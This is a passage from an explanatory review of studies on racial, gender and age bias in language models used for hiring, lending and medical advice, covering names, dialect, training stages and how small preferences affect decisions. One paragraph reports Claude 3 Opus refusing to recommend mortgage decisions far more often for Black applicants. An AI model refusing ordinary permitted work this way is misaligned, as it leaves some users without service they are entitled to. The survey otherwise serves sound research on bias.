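If the groups are equal in size, Black candidates score on average 0.04 points above white men, and white candidates 0.11 points above them. A comparison by race alone would have shown a gap of only 0.07 points and hidden the penalty for Black men. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of the candidates reached, the differences would raise the chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lower it by 1.4 for Black men.

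In a University of Washington experiment, Black men again did badly, but so did women, who had done well in the earlier experiment. *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (University of Washington, 2024) describes how three embedding models ranked real résumés under different names. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find the résumés closest to a job description. According to HR Dive, the models favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, and never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's.

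Names also affect the advice a model gives about another person. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked a November 2023 version of GPT-4 how much to offer for a used bicycle, who would win a chess match, what salary to offer a new employee, and similar questions. They wrote 42 prompts, put 40 names into each and repeated every combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. Most of the advice favoured people with white or male names, and people with Black women's names got the worst results. For example, the model suggested much lower opening offers for a bicycle or car when the seller had a Black name. Only the questions about basketball players consistently produced more favourable predictions for Black names.

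Haim and colleagues then varied how much other information the prompt contained. When it included an estimate of the bicycle's or car's value, the suggested offers became virtually identical. Descriptions without a number were less reliable. Adding details about a house created a racial gap where there had been none, and in some answers GPT-4 used the name to guess the house's location, stating its assumption that a white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot.

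Names also carry information about age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small open models choose, 300,000 times, which of two first names better fitted a sentence. They took the names from the most popular American baby names of the 1980s and 2010s and estimated from a separate dataset how strongly each name suggests that its owner is white. The models tended to prefer women's names, names from the 1980s and common names. Gender had the largest influence, followed by age and popularity.

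The preference for older names may not be a bias, because several of the sentences were about people celebrating a 45th birthday, saving for retirement or attending a 20th school reunion, and a name from the 1980s is the better guess for these. Bhetwal and colleagues also report a preference for white names, but in their regression it appears in only three of the five models. The order of the names mattered far more. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second, which the researchers handled by randomising the order. Bhetwal and colleagues also identify one of the models inconsistently, as Llama 3.2 1B in one place and Llama 3.1 8B in another.

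Some newer tests have found that names have little effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) made 80 versions of each résumé with Indian men's and women's names and found no overall difference in scores, although scores may still have differed for some combinations of model and job.

### Dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues signalled race through dialect alone, without names or labels. They adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners judge a speaker they hear in two dialects. The models read 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They also read unmatched tweets in each dialect. For each text, the models completed a sentence about the kind of person who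 would say it.

For each adjective, such as "lazy", the researchers compared its probability after the two versions of a tweet:

score = average over all pairs of ln(P(lazy | African American English) ÷ P(lazy | standard English)).

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the first version and 0.1% after the second, the pair contributes ln 2 = 0.69. A positive score means the model associates the adjective with African American English.

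Twelve language models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than the stereotypes that white American students reported in 1933. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

Dialect also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial where a defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants whose tweet was in African American English and 62.1% of those whose tweet was in standard English. When asked to sentence a murderer to life imprisonment or death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English. No court decides cases this way,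 so the figures are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size in a real trial.

All of these models are now old, but the bias has appeared in later ones. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They generally rated the African American English version as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate, and as more aggressive. To measure the gap on each trait, the researchers used

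d = average difference between the two ratings ÷ standard deviation of the differences.

The gaps grew when a model saw both versions side by side, as it might when comparing two applicants. They also grew when the prompt named the dialect, which Kondapally and colleagues describe as contrary to earlier work. But Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dialect with a direct question about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and named its dialect. A model can give a flattering answer about African Americans in general and still mark down a piece of writing, even more so when the prompt names its dialect.

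### Different signals for the same group

Most of these experiments used a single signal, and they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the signal's effect. The study by Tonneau and colleagues can isolate it because it tested all four signals with the same questions and models. Besides the medical questions, users asked what starting salary to request and whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law. Race and gender should not have affected any of the answers. Including variations, the study used 14.8 million prompts.

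The researchers calculated how much each signal changed the answer to each question, compared with a prompt that had no signal. They then checked whether two signals changed the same answers in the same way. The changes had an average correlation of 0.98 for Black and white users with the same type of signal, but 0.66 for users of the same race with different types of signal. The way a prompt conveyed race therefore affected the answers more than which race it conveyed.

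The choice of signal could reverse the conclusion about bias. Across three models and three kinds of question, eight of the nine combinations had at least one signal that favoured Black users and another that favoured white users, and chance could not easily explain the difference. The same was true of men and women in eight combinations. The result from a single signal differed from the majority on which group was favoured in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Results based on names usually matched the majority and showed little difference between the races, while those based on dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations.

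The dialect result needs some care because Tonneau and colleagues compared African American English with a standard English prompt that gave no signal of race. This is less like comparing a Black name with a white name, where both names signal race. Still, the reversals mean that a bank whose files contain names but no racial labels cannot rely on a test that used labels.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found no such reversal. Starting from evidence that American clinicians undertreat pain in Black patients, Young and Matthews predicted that labels stating a patient's race would make models careful, hiding a bias that names would reveal. They first gave four open models six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone, with either a label or a name. They then repeated the test on 17 models, adding 50 cases written by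 clinicians.

The second test involved 1,386 comparisons between patients. At the usual 5% level, about 70 would look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none was significant. Pain ratings differed by at most one point on a ten-point scale. When the researchers applied the correction to each model separately, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients.

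Young and Matthews are less certain about prescriptions, because their first test could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. But the choice of model clearly mattered more than the patient's race. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

### Why the results reverse

A signal such as a name conveys more than the attribute it stands for. In the house-buying advice, a white name suggested an expensive neighbourhood. When Haim and colleagues added estimated values to the prompts, so the model no longer had to guess the price, most of the gaps in the other purchases disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that names affected the advice partly through the prices they implied.

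Dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of the whole question, so the model may react to style rather than race. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with a readability formula that uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. African American English lowered the estimate and earlier conversations raised it. The estimate helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and question, even after the researchers accounted for the race they had signalled and the race the model inferred. Each additional year in the estimate was associated with a change of about $250 in GPT-5.2's salary advice. OLMo 2's results also suggest that style matters, because its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other two models, even though it never inferred that a user who wrote in African American English was Black.

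Readability is a crude measure of style, and the statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in the answers. Hofmann and colleagues repeated their older test with Appalachian English and with text full of random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes. The stereotypes also grew stronger as texts contained more features of African American English. It is still unclear whether newer models react to the dialect, to its association with Black speakers or to both. The answer also matters for people who use a chatbot themselves, since they cannot leave their own writing style out of a question.

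Another explanation is that developers have trained models to avoid open prejudice without addressing subtler kinds. People who rate a model's answers can easily spot an insult about Black Americans, but are less likely to notice that a model gives worse jobs to people who write "they be feelin". Hofmann and colleagues examined this by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for speakers of African American English barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This fits the explanation, but the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

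The mortgage experiment suggests that labels can make a model more cautious. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to recommend a decision on the grounds that lending should not depend on race. This caution is itself unequal service, because even after Bowen and colleagues had repeated each request up to ten times, the model had answered 99.6% of the requests about white applicants but only 74.3% of those about Black applicants.

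Newer evidence does not show that names and other indirect signals generally reveal more bias than labels do, as we would expect if training had mainly taught models to hide bias when they see a label. Young and Matthews found no reliable bias with either labels or names. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which compared six types of signal, found larger differences between groups with highly explicit signals than with subtle ones. Anthropic's earlier test of Claude 2.0 also found larger effects in favour of Black people with labels than with names.

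Training may instead have overcorrected, so that models now favour the groups their developers wanted to protect. Gaebler and colleagues suggest this explanation for applications to teaching jobs. An and colleagues consider it alongside the possibility that the training text overrepresents certain social views. Neither team tested it. Overcorrection would explain a preference for women more easily than the low scores for Black men. Chupilkin leaves the cause open and proposes comparing the same model at different stages of training.

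Differences between tasks and models are easiest to demonstrate because a researcher can keep the signal fixed. Bowen and colleagues gave several models identical files with identical labels and found approval gaps from zero to 32 percentage points. Haim and colleagues used the same names throughout, and the disparity changed direction when the question was about basketball. With OLMo 2, African American English raised the user's results on two of the three kinds of question and lowered them on the third.

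Disparities can also depend on whether a model judges cases separately or together. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested names in hiring, lending and medical triage, where a model decides which patients need care first. Young and Matthews report that none of the 36 comparisons announced in advance remained significant after correction. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them one at a time made about as much difference as changing the group that the name suggested. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found larger dialect gaps when the model saw two texts together. An employer that tests a model on single résumés therefore needs to test it again before using it to rank a shortlist.

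## How training produces and changes group associations

A model's associations with a name partly determine whether that name helps or harms an applicant. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then use examples and feedback to shape how it answers (post-training). A model that keeps a record of its own decisions can also form new associations during use.

### Associations from text

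During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

Suppose that 90% of the training sentences beginning "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and 10% with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, its average error is

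error = −[0.9 × ln q + 0.1 × ln(1 − q)].

A model that treats the sexes alike (*q* = 0.5) has an error of 0.69. The error is lowest, at 0.33, when *q* = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model to associate nurses with women, just as it pushes the model to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

The same process can link older workers with retirement, or certain names with poverty, if the training text links them. Models represent words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so an association with one name can spread to others. Writers also tend to mention what surprises them and leave out what they take for granted, so the model learns how people write about nurses, which may not match who actually works as a nurse.

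Marion Thaler and colleagues traced links between gender and occupation from a public collection of training text into the model OLMo-7B and found that the pretrained model exaggerated those links, according to *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026). *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) also found that models can absorb biases from their training text.

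An association can affect a judgement without being mentioned, because the model computes its answer from the whole prompt. Suppose an applicant's finances alone would give "approve" log-odds of 0.5, a probability of 62%. If the applicant's name often appears in text about debt, it might lower the log-odds by 0.2 and the probability to 57%. This can happen even if neither the prompt nor the answer mentions race. Dialect had this kind of effect in the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues.

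### Two tests for hidden associations

Asking a model directly about a stereotype may reveal little. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) devised two indirect tests and applied them to eight models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on existing tests. It declined to guess on 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions. On Anthropic's 70 decisions, with attributes such as race and gender stated, it answered "yes" 90.8% of the time for Black people and 89.2% for white people, and 90.3% of the time for women and 89.5% for men.

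The word association test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. A typical prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office". The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit it − 1.

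A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means every word went to the stereotyped name. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities. This answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

In the relative decision test, the model chooses between two people. In one prompt, it writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple who will run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It then decides who should run which. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 50% means no bias.

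The tests covered 21 stereotypes with 33,600 prompts. These are some of the word association scores:

| Association | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" with unpleasant words, "white" with pleasant ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Older people with negative words | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Women with home, men with career | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Women with humanities, men with science | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
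| Black names with negative words | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.03 |

The models' decisions were less stereotyped than their word associations but were biased in the same direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reported significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 tended to recommend Black candidates for secretary jobs and white candidates for executive jobs. Models also made unfavourable decisions about older managers. Larger models had stronger word associations but not more biased decisions.

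The race scores need to be read cautiously because "black" is also a colour, associated in English with gloom and misfortune, and the association nearly vanished when the prompt used Black names. The decision test is better evidence because it describes people. But it forces the model to give each person a different role, so even a slight preference can produce the same choice nearly every time. A high score therefore shows a consistent preference, but it doesn't show that the preference would outweigh a real difference in qualifications.

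These patterns are also hard to detect in a single answer. Suggesting that Ben run the management workshop is unobjectionable once, but it becomes a problem if the model consistently gives that role to people named Ben. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for hate, harassment and similar problems, it flagged none of the decisions about race.

### What post-training changes

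Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to make the better of two answers more likely. Some developers add a stage that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics. These stages change which answers the model tends to give, but they do not erase what it learned from text.

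Researchers can examine each training stage of OLMo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI released its training data and a copy of the model after every stage. Gadhia and colleagues asked four copies of the 7-billion-parameter version for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. Another model then classified the gender of each main character.

| Copy of OLMo 3 | Odds of a female character, relative to the pretrained copy | Share of women, if the pretrained copy's share is 50% |
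|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 73% |
| After training on checkable problems | 3.14 | 76% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely, so the later increases are uncertain.

After post-training, more of the workers described were women, but the occupational stereotypes remained. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the least likely. The fine-tuning examples do not obviously explain the increase, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly paired the 15 occupations with men.

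The tilt towards women also began before post-training. In nearly all of the 84 occupations checked, the pretrained version made a larger share of characters female than women's share of that occupation in the US workforce. This version could not follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue. Part of the difference between it and the later versions may therefore come from the prompt.

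Other comparisons also suggest that post-training changes how bias appears more than it removes it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored how strongly models associated different groups with expertise. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same. Gemma 2 9B was an exception, giving white people lower scores after post-training. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied three post-training methods to Llama 3 and compared open bias with hidden bias revealed by dialect. Gadhia and colleagues cite it as evidence that post-training leaves the underlying associations in place.

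Post-training can also add bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested hiring decisions with the OLMo checkpoints and traced an increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning. The same stage produced the largest improvement in selecting applicants by education, experience and similar merits, so an employer who used the earlier checkpoint to avoid the added age bias would lose that improvement.

### The preference for women and minorities

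Many recent audits, including Chupilkin's with 18 models, find that models favour women and Black applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. The paper suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, but notes that a clean test would need models that differ only in whether they had post-training.

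*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports an experiment close to that test. It compared ten pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families before and after post-training. Each model chose between two résumés 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. The résumés differed in qualifications and had a section stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status. A regression separated the effect of each attribute from the effect of the qualifications.

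Post-training raised the advantage for women by 0.101 in log-odds, or 396%, and the advantage for Black candidates by 0.077, or 413%. By these figures, a woman's chance of winning against an equally qualified man would rise from about 50.6% to 53.2%, and a Black candidate's chance against an equally qualified white candidate would rise from 50.5% to 52.4%.

The large percentages partly reflect how badly the pretrained models did the task. Their choices had almost nothing to do with qualifications, and random choices shrink every effect in such a regression. Post-training made the advantage for women about 5 times as large, but it also made the weight of each qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, being a woman therefore counted only about 10% to 50% more than before, and the result for Black candidates is similar. Much of the apparent amplification may come from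 models learning to choose consistently.

Simple overcorrection also does not explain some of the results well. Post-training increased the penalty against disabled candidates, who should have gained if it had taught models to favour every disadvantaged group. It also introduced an extra penalty for women and Black candidates whose résumés listed no work experience. The models rewarded good qualifications more in these groups but treated missing information less favourably, which is more complicated than adding a fixed bonus.

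Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that the content of the training examples explains why disabled candidates fared worse. In the safety portion of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, conversations advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. They also measured how changing a candidate's label shifted the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. In the later layers of the largest OLMo 3 model, post-training raised this effect for women and Black candidates and slightly lowered it for disabled candidates. The pattern fits their explanation, but comparing three groups cannot show that the examples caused it, which would require retraining the model with different examples.

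There is good evidence that post-training enlarges these preferences in open models, but which part of post-training is responsible is still unknown. None of these studies retrained a model without the safety examples. The matched pairs also did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose pretrained versions are not public, so the cause of the preference in those models is still a guess.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

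A model can also acquire a stereotype that no training text contains. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game that psychologists had already given to people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on filling 40 jobs. Each job has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

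The jobs fall into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors and teachers are in one type, lawyers and managers in another, childcare aides and waiters in another, and janitors and cashiers in the last. Suppose a model repeats whatever has worked and switches groups after a failure:

| Round | Vacancy | Group hired | Result | Next time for this type of job |
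|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | Aima | Failure | Try another group |
| 2 | Janitor | Weki | Success | Hire a Weki again |
| 3 | Teacher | Tufa | Success | Hire a Tufa again |
| 4 | Cashier | Weki | Success | Hire a Weki again |
| 5 | Doctor | Tufa | Success | Hire a Tufa again |

After five rounds, the Tufa look like good doctors and the Aima like bad ones, although the Aima applicant was just unlucky. If the model keeps choosing the Tufa, no Aima gets another chance to improve the group's record. The model can't detect the mistake from its points either, because the Tufa succeed 90% of the time, the same rate as every other group. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had proposed in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people form false stereotypes this way, by settling on what works before trying enough alternatives.

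Wu and colleagues measured the sorting with a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average of H over the four groups, where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to each type of job. *H* is 0 if a group gets only one type and 2 if it gets all four equally. The index therefore runs from 0, for no sorting, to 2, when every group gets only one type of job.

| Player | Stratification index |
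|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The strongest models from each family averaged 1.39, about 65% higher than people. These figures come from an early version with 16 models. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the version published in 2026 had 15. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

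For most models, the groups ended up in different jobs each time the game restarted, as we would expect if early luck determined which group got which job. Claude Sonnet 4's results varied less when it answered directly. Wu and colleagues also gave models single vacancies with no history, and combined 400 of these choices. Claude's index was 0.23, which they count as unbiased because it is below 0.25. But 400 random choices would score only about 0.02, because chance differences shrink as the number of choices grows. So some of Claude's sorting probably came from existing reactions to the invented names.

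Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Models that scored better on BBQ did worse on this test. Wu and colleagues suggest that a capable model makes more use of past results, while a weak one chooses closer to random. This is plausible, but the extra inferences were poor. In a variant where each group really was best at one type of job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

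### Attempts to stop the sorting

Reasoning before answering reduced the sorting only slightly in most models, and making the answers more random had little effect. Instructions to be fair helped some models, but not reliably. A diversity bonus worked much better. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier hires from that group for that type of job).

Assigning a third Tufa to one type of job would add a bonus of 1/3, while assigning a first Reku would add a bonus of 1. If both are equally likely to succeed, the Reku is worth 1.9 points on average and the Tufa 1.23. With this bonus, nearly every model sorted the groups into different jobs less than random choice would, although Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased.

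The bonus would be hard to use in real hiring. It lowers the number of successful hires when groups do differ in suitability for the jobs. A US employer that rewarded software for choosing applicants by race would also risk a disparate-treatment claim.

Giving the model more relevant information is a more practical remedy. In another version, models assigned refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. But the index measured only sorting by ethnicity, so a model that switched to sorting people by age would have appeared to improve.

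The experiment does not predict how much sorting would occur in a company, because employers rarely learn within seconds whether a hire was a success, and real applicants differ in more ways than their group. The risk arises when a hiring agent keeps notes on how earlier recruits turned out, since a model that judges each résumé afresh cannot form stereotypes like these.

### Data, training or use

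The stereotypes about carpenters and nurses come from the training text, since OLMo 3 had them before post-training and kept them afterwards. The dialect stereotypes probably do too, because they changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Post-training enlarges the preference for women and Black candidates, at least in open models, and increases age bias in OLMo. In OLMo, the age bias and most of the shift towards female characters appeared during training on example answers, before preference training began, so they can't be attributed to human feedback in particular. The source of the low scores that An and colleagues found for Black men has not been established.

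If the pretrained version of a commercial model is secret, an employer cannot tell whether a stereotype came from pretraining or post-training. To test for stereotypes formed during use, the employer can still delete the model's record of past hires and check whether it ranks the same applicants differently.

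## From a small preference to a decision

Many of the preferences researchers have measured in language models are small. For example, the 18 models Chupilkin tested rated women only about half a point out of 100 higher than men. Whether a gap of that size changes who gets a job depends on how the employer uses the ratings.

### Where the cut-off falls

Suppose a model scores applicants from two groups. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.1 standard deviations below group A's. The two curves overlap almost entirely. If an employer picked one applicant at random from each group, the one from A would have the higher score only 53% of the time.

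Now suppose the employer accepts everyone above a cut-off *c*, measured in standard deviations above A's average. If Φ(*c*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *c*, then

selection ratio = (1 − Φ(c + 0.1)) ÷ (1 − Φ(c)).

| Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Selection ratio | Shortfall for B, with 10,000 applicants from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.92 | 398 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 164 |
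| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 | 24 |

The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards the top, so the same small shift removes a larger fraction of the applicants above a higher cutoff. With the same scores, the model satisfies the four-fifths rule when the employer accepts half of group A but breaks it when the employer accepts 1%. Although the ratio gets worse, the number of people who lose out falls from 398 to 24.

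A lenient cut-off can hide a disparity too. If the employer turns away only the lowest 1% of A, it turns away 1.3% of B. The selection ratio is then 0.997, but applicants from B are 30% more likely to be rejected than those from A.

Real scores don't follow a smooth bell curve. Many applicants may share a score, as with the perfect 100s in Chupilkin's experiment, so a half-point gap may change nothing at one cut-off and a lot at the next. An employer therefore has to count who passes at the cut-off it uses.

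### One applicant at a time

When models score applicants one at a time, the average gaps between groups are often near zero. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models rate each CV from 1 to 10, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. CVs with women's names scored slightly higher on average, but the effect size was only 0.09, and no single model showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

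That 0.09 looks like the gap in the example above, but it is probably smaller. The published test statistic is 16.14, and 22 models rating 1,400 CVs under two names makes 30,800 pairs of ratings. Since

16.14 ÷ √30,800 = 0.09,

the effect size appears to be in units of how much the two ratings of one CV differ. Two ratings of the same CV usually differ less than ratings of different candidates do, so measured against the spread among candidates, the gap would shrink further.

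A result near zero can also come from a weak test. *Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 audit of three current models, found minimal but conditional bias in résumé scores. It also argues that studies rarely confirm that their method could detect bias at all.

### A choice between two people

The same CVs produced a much clearer preference when the models had to choose. Rozado used language models to write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Each of the 22 models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (all now superseded), read a job description and two CVs from that profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. It then said who was better qualified. The model saw every pair a second time with the names swapped, so that each CV belonged once to a man and once to a woman:

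22 models × 70 professions × 10 jobs × 2 versions = 30,800 choices.

| What the models saw | Result |
|---|---|
| First names only | Woman chosen 56.9% of the time |
| First names and a line stating gender | Woman chosen 58.9% of the time |
| "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", with men and women alternating | No gender gap |
| First names only, counted by position | First-listed candidate chosen 63.5% of the time |

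All 22 models chose women significantly more often than men. Women were also chosen more often in all 70 professions, although the difference was not significant for carpenters.

Because each pair appeared twice, the 56.9% also says something about single decisions. A model that judged only the CVs would choose the woman once in each pair of trials. The share of pairs in which the woman won both times, minus the share in which the man did, is

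2 × 0.569 − 1 = 0.138.

So in at least about 14% of the pairs, the woman won whichever CV she had. The men's selection rate was 0.76 times the women's, as low as the ratio for the top 1% in the example with normal distributions.

When a model has to choose between two similar CVs, even a small preference can decide the outcome. Suppose a woman's name adds 0.1 to a CV's score, and the difference in merit between two CVs follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The woman wins with probability Φ(0.1 ÷ *s*), which is 54% if *s* is 1 and 69% if *s* is 0.2. If the CVs are identical apart from the names, she always wins. Rozado's CVs were all of similar quality, so the experiment does not show how often a woman's name would outweigh a real difference in qualifications. Rozado argues that finalists for a job are usually this close too, which is reasonable,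 though few employers would let a model make the final choice.

The order of the CVs mattered about twice as much as gender. Twenty-one of the 22 models favoured the first CV, and the other, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the second. Position is not a protected attribute, but an employer that always lists applicants in the same order, such as by surname, gives some of them an unearned advantage. If surnames early in the alphabet are more common in one ethnic group, this creates an ethnic disparity even if the model has no ethnic preference.

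Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, extended the method to 24 kinds of decision and 20 models. In 12 of the decisions, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, being chosen was good for the person, and the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Only the two medical decisions in this set, about urgent treatment and an organ transplant, showed no significant difference. In the other 12, such as a layoff or an eviction, being chosen was bad, and the models chose men 51.3% of the time. Ethnicity made very little difference in either set.

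A simple preference for women does not easily explain the near-parity in layoffs. If the model rated women more highly, it should pick men for layoffs roughly as often as it picks women for promotions. It would pick women for layoffs too if it just tended to name the woman regardless of the question. A mix of the two tendencies could cancel out, but the experiment cannot show whether this happened. The advantage of coming first also mostly disappeared when the outcome was bad, which suggests that the wording of the question influences both the gender and order effects.

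Forced choice can also favour men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 real job advertisements and asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. Most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. Both the models and the task differed from Rozado's. Rozado's models had two detailed CVs to compare, whereas these had only an advertisement and two equally qualified candidates, which left them little basis for choosing except what they associated with the job.

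### Ranking a pool

An employer with 1,000 applicants cannot sensibly compare them two at a time, because they form 499,500 pairs. Retrieval with an embedding model is cheaper, since the software only has to find the résumés whose lists of numbers are closest to the job description's. The usual measure of closeness between a job *j* and a résumé *r* is

similarity = (j · r) ÷ (|j| × |r|).

Here j · r means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |j| and |r| are the lengths of the arrows, and the similarity is 1 when they point the same way. Everything in the résumé, including the name at the top, affects its list of numbers. Applicants for the same job often have similar résumés and therefore similar scores, so a tiny change in score can move someone many places in the ranking.

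Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used this method in the University of Washington experiment whose models favoured white names 85% of the time. The models favoured Black names less than 10% of the time, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*. Wilson told the magazine that Black men did worse than Black women, although one theory had predicted the worst results for Black women because the models generally favoured men and white people.

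These percentages are the share of comparisons between groups of names in which one group had a statistically significant lead, whether large or small. The 85% figure therefore does not mean that white names filled 85% of the places on the shortlist. As Rozado notes, the length of the résumé and how common the name was in text also affected who was selected. The embedding models are now old, so the experiment is best read as evidence that a name can matter in retrieval, not as a prediction of what current software would do.

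Newer evidence suggests that such rankings are fragile. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open models rewrite real résumés to suit real job advertisements in eight occupations. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original résumé did not support, which explained some of the change. Replacing or removing the unsupported material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in fit, yet more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. Pappalardo did not compare men with women or Black with white applicants. But if changes in wording can displace this many candidates, a small difference in how a model words men's and women's résumés could also cause someone to lose a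 place.

### When one model reads what another wrote

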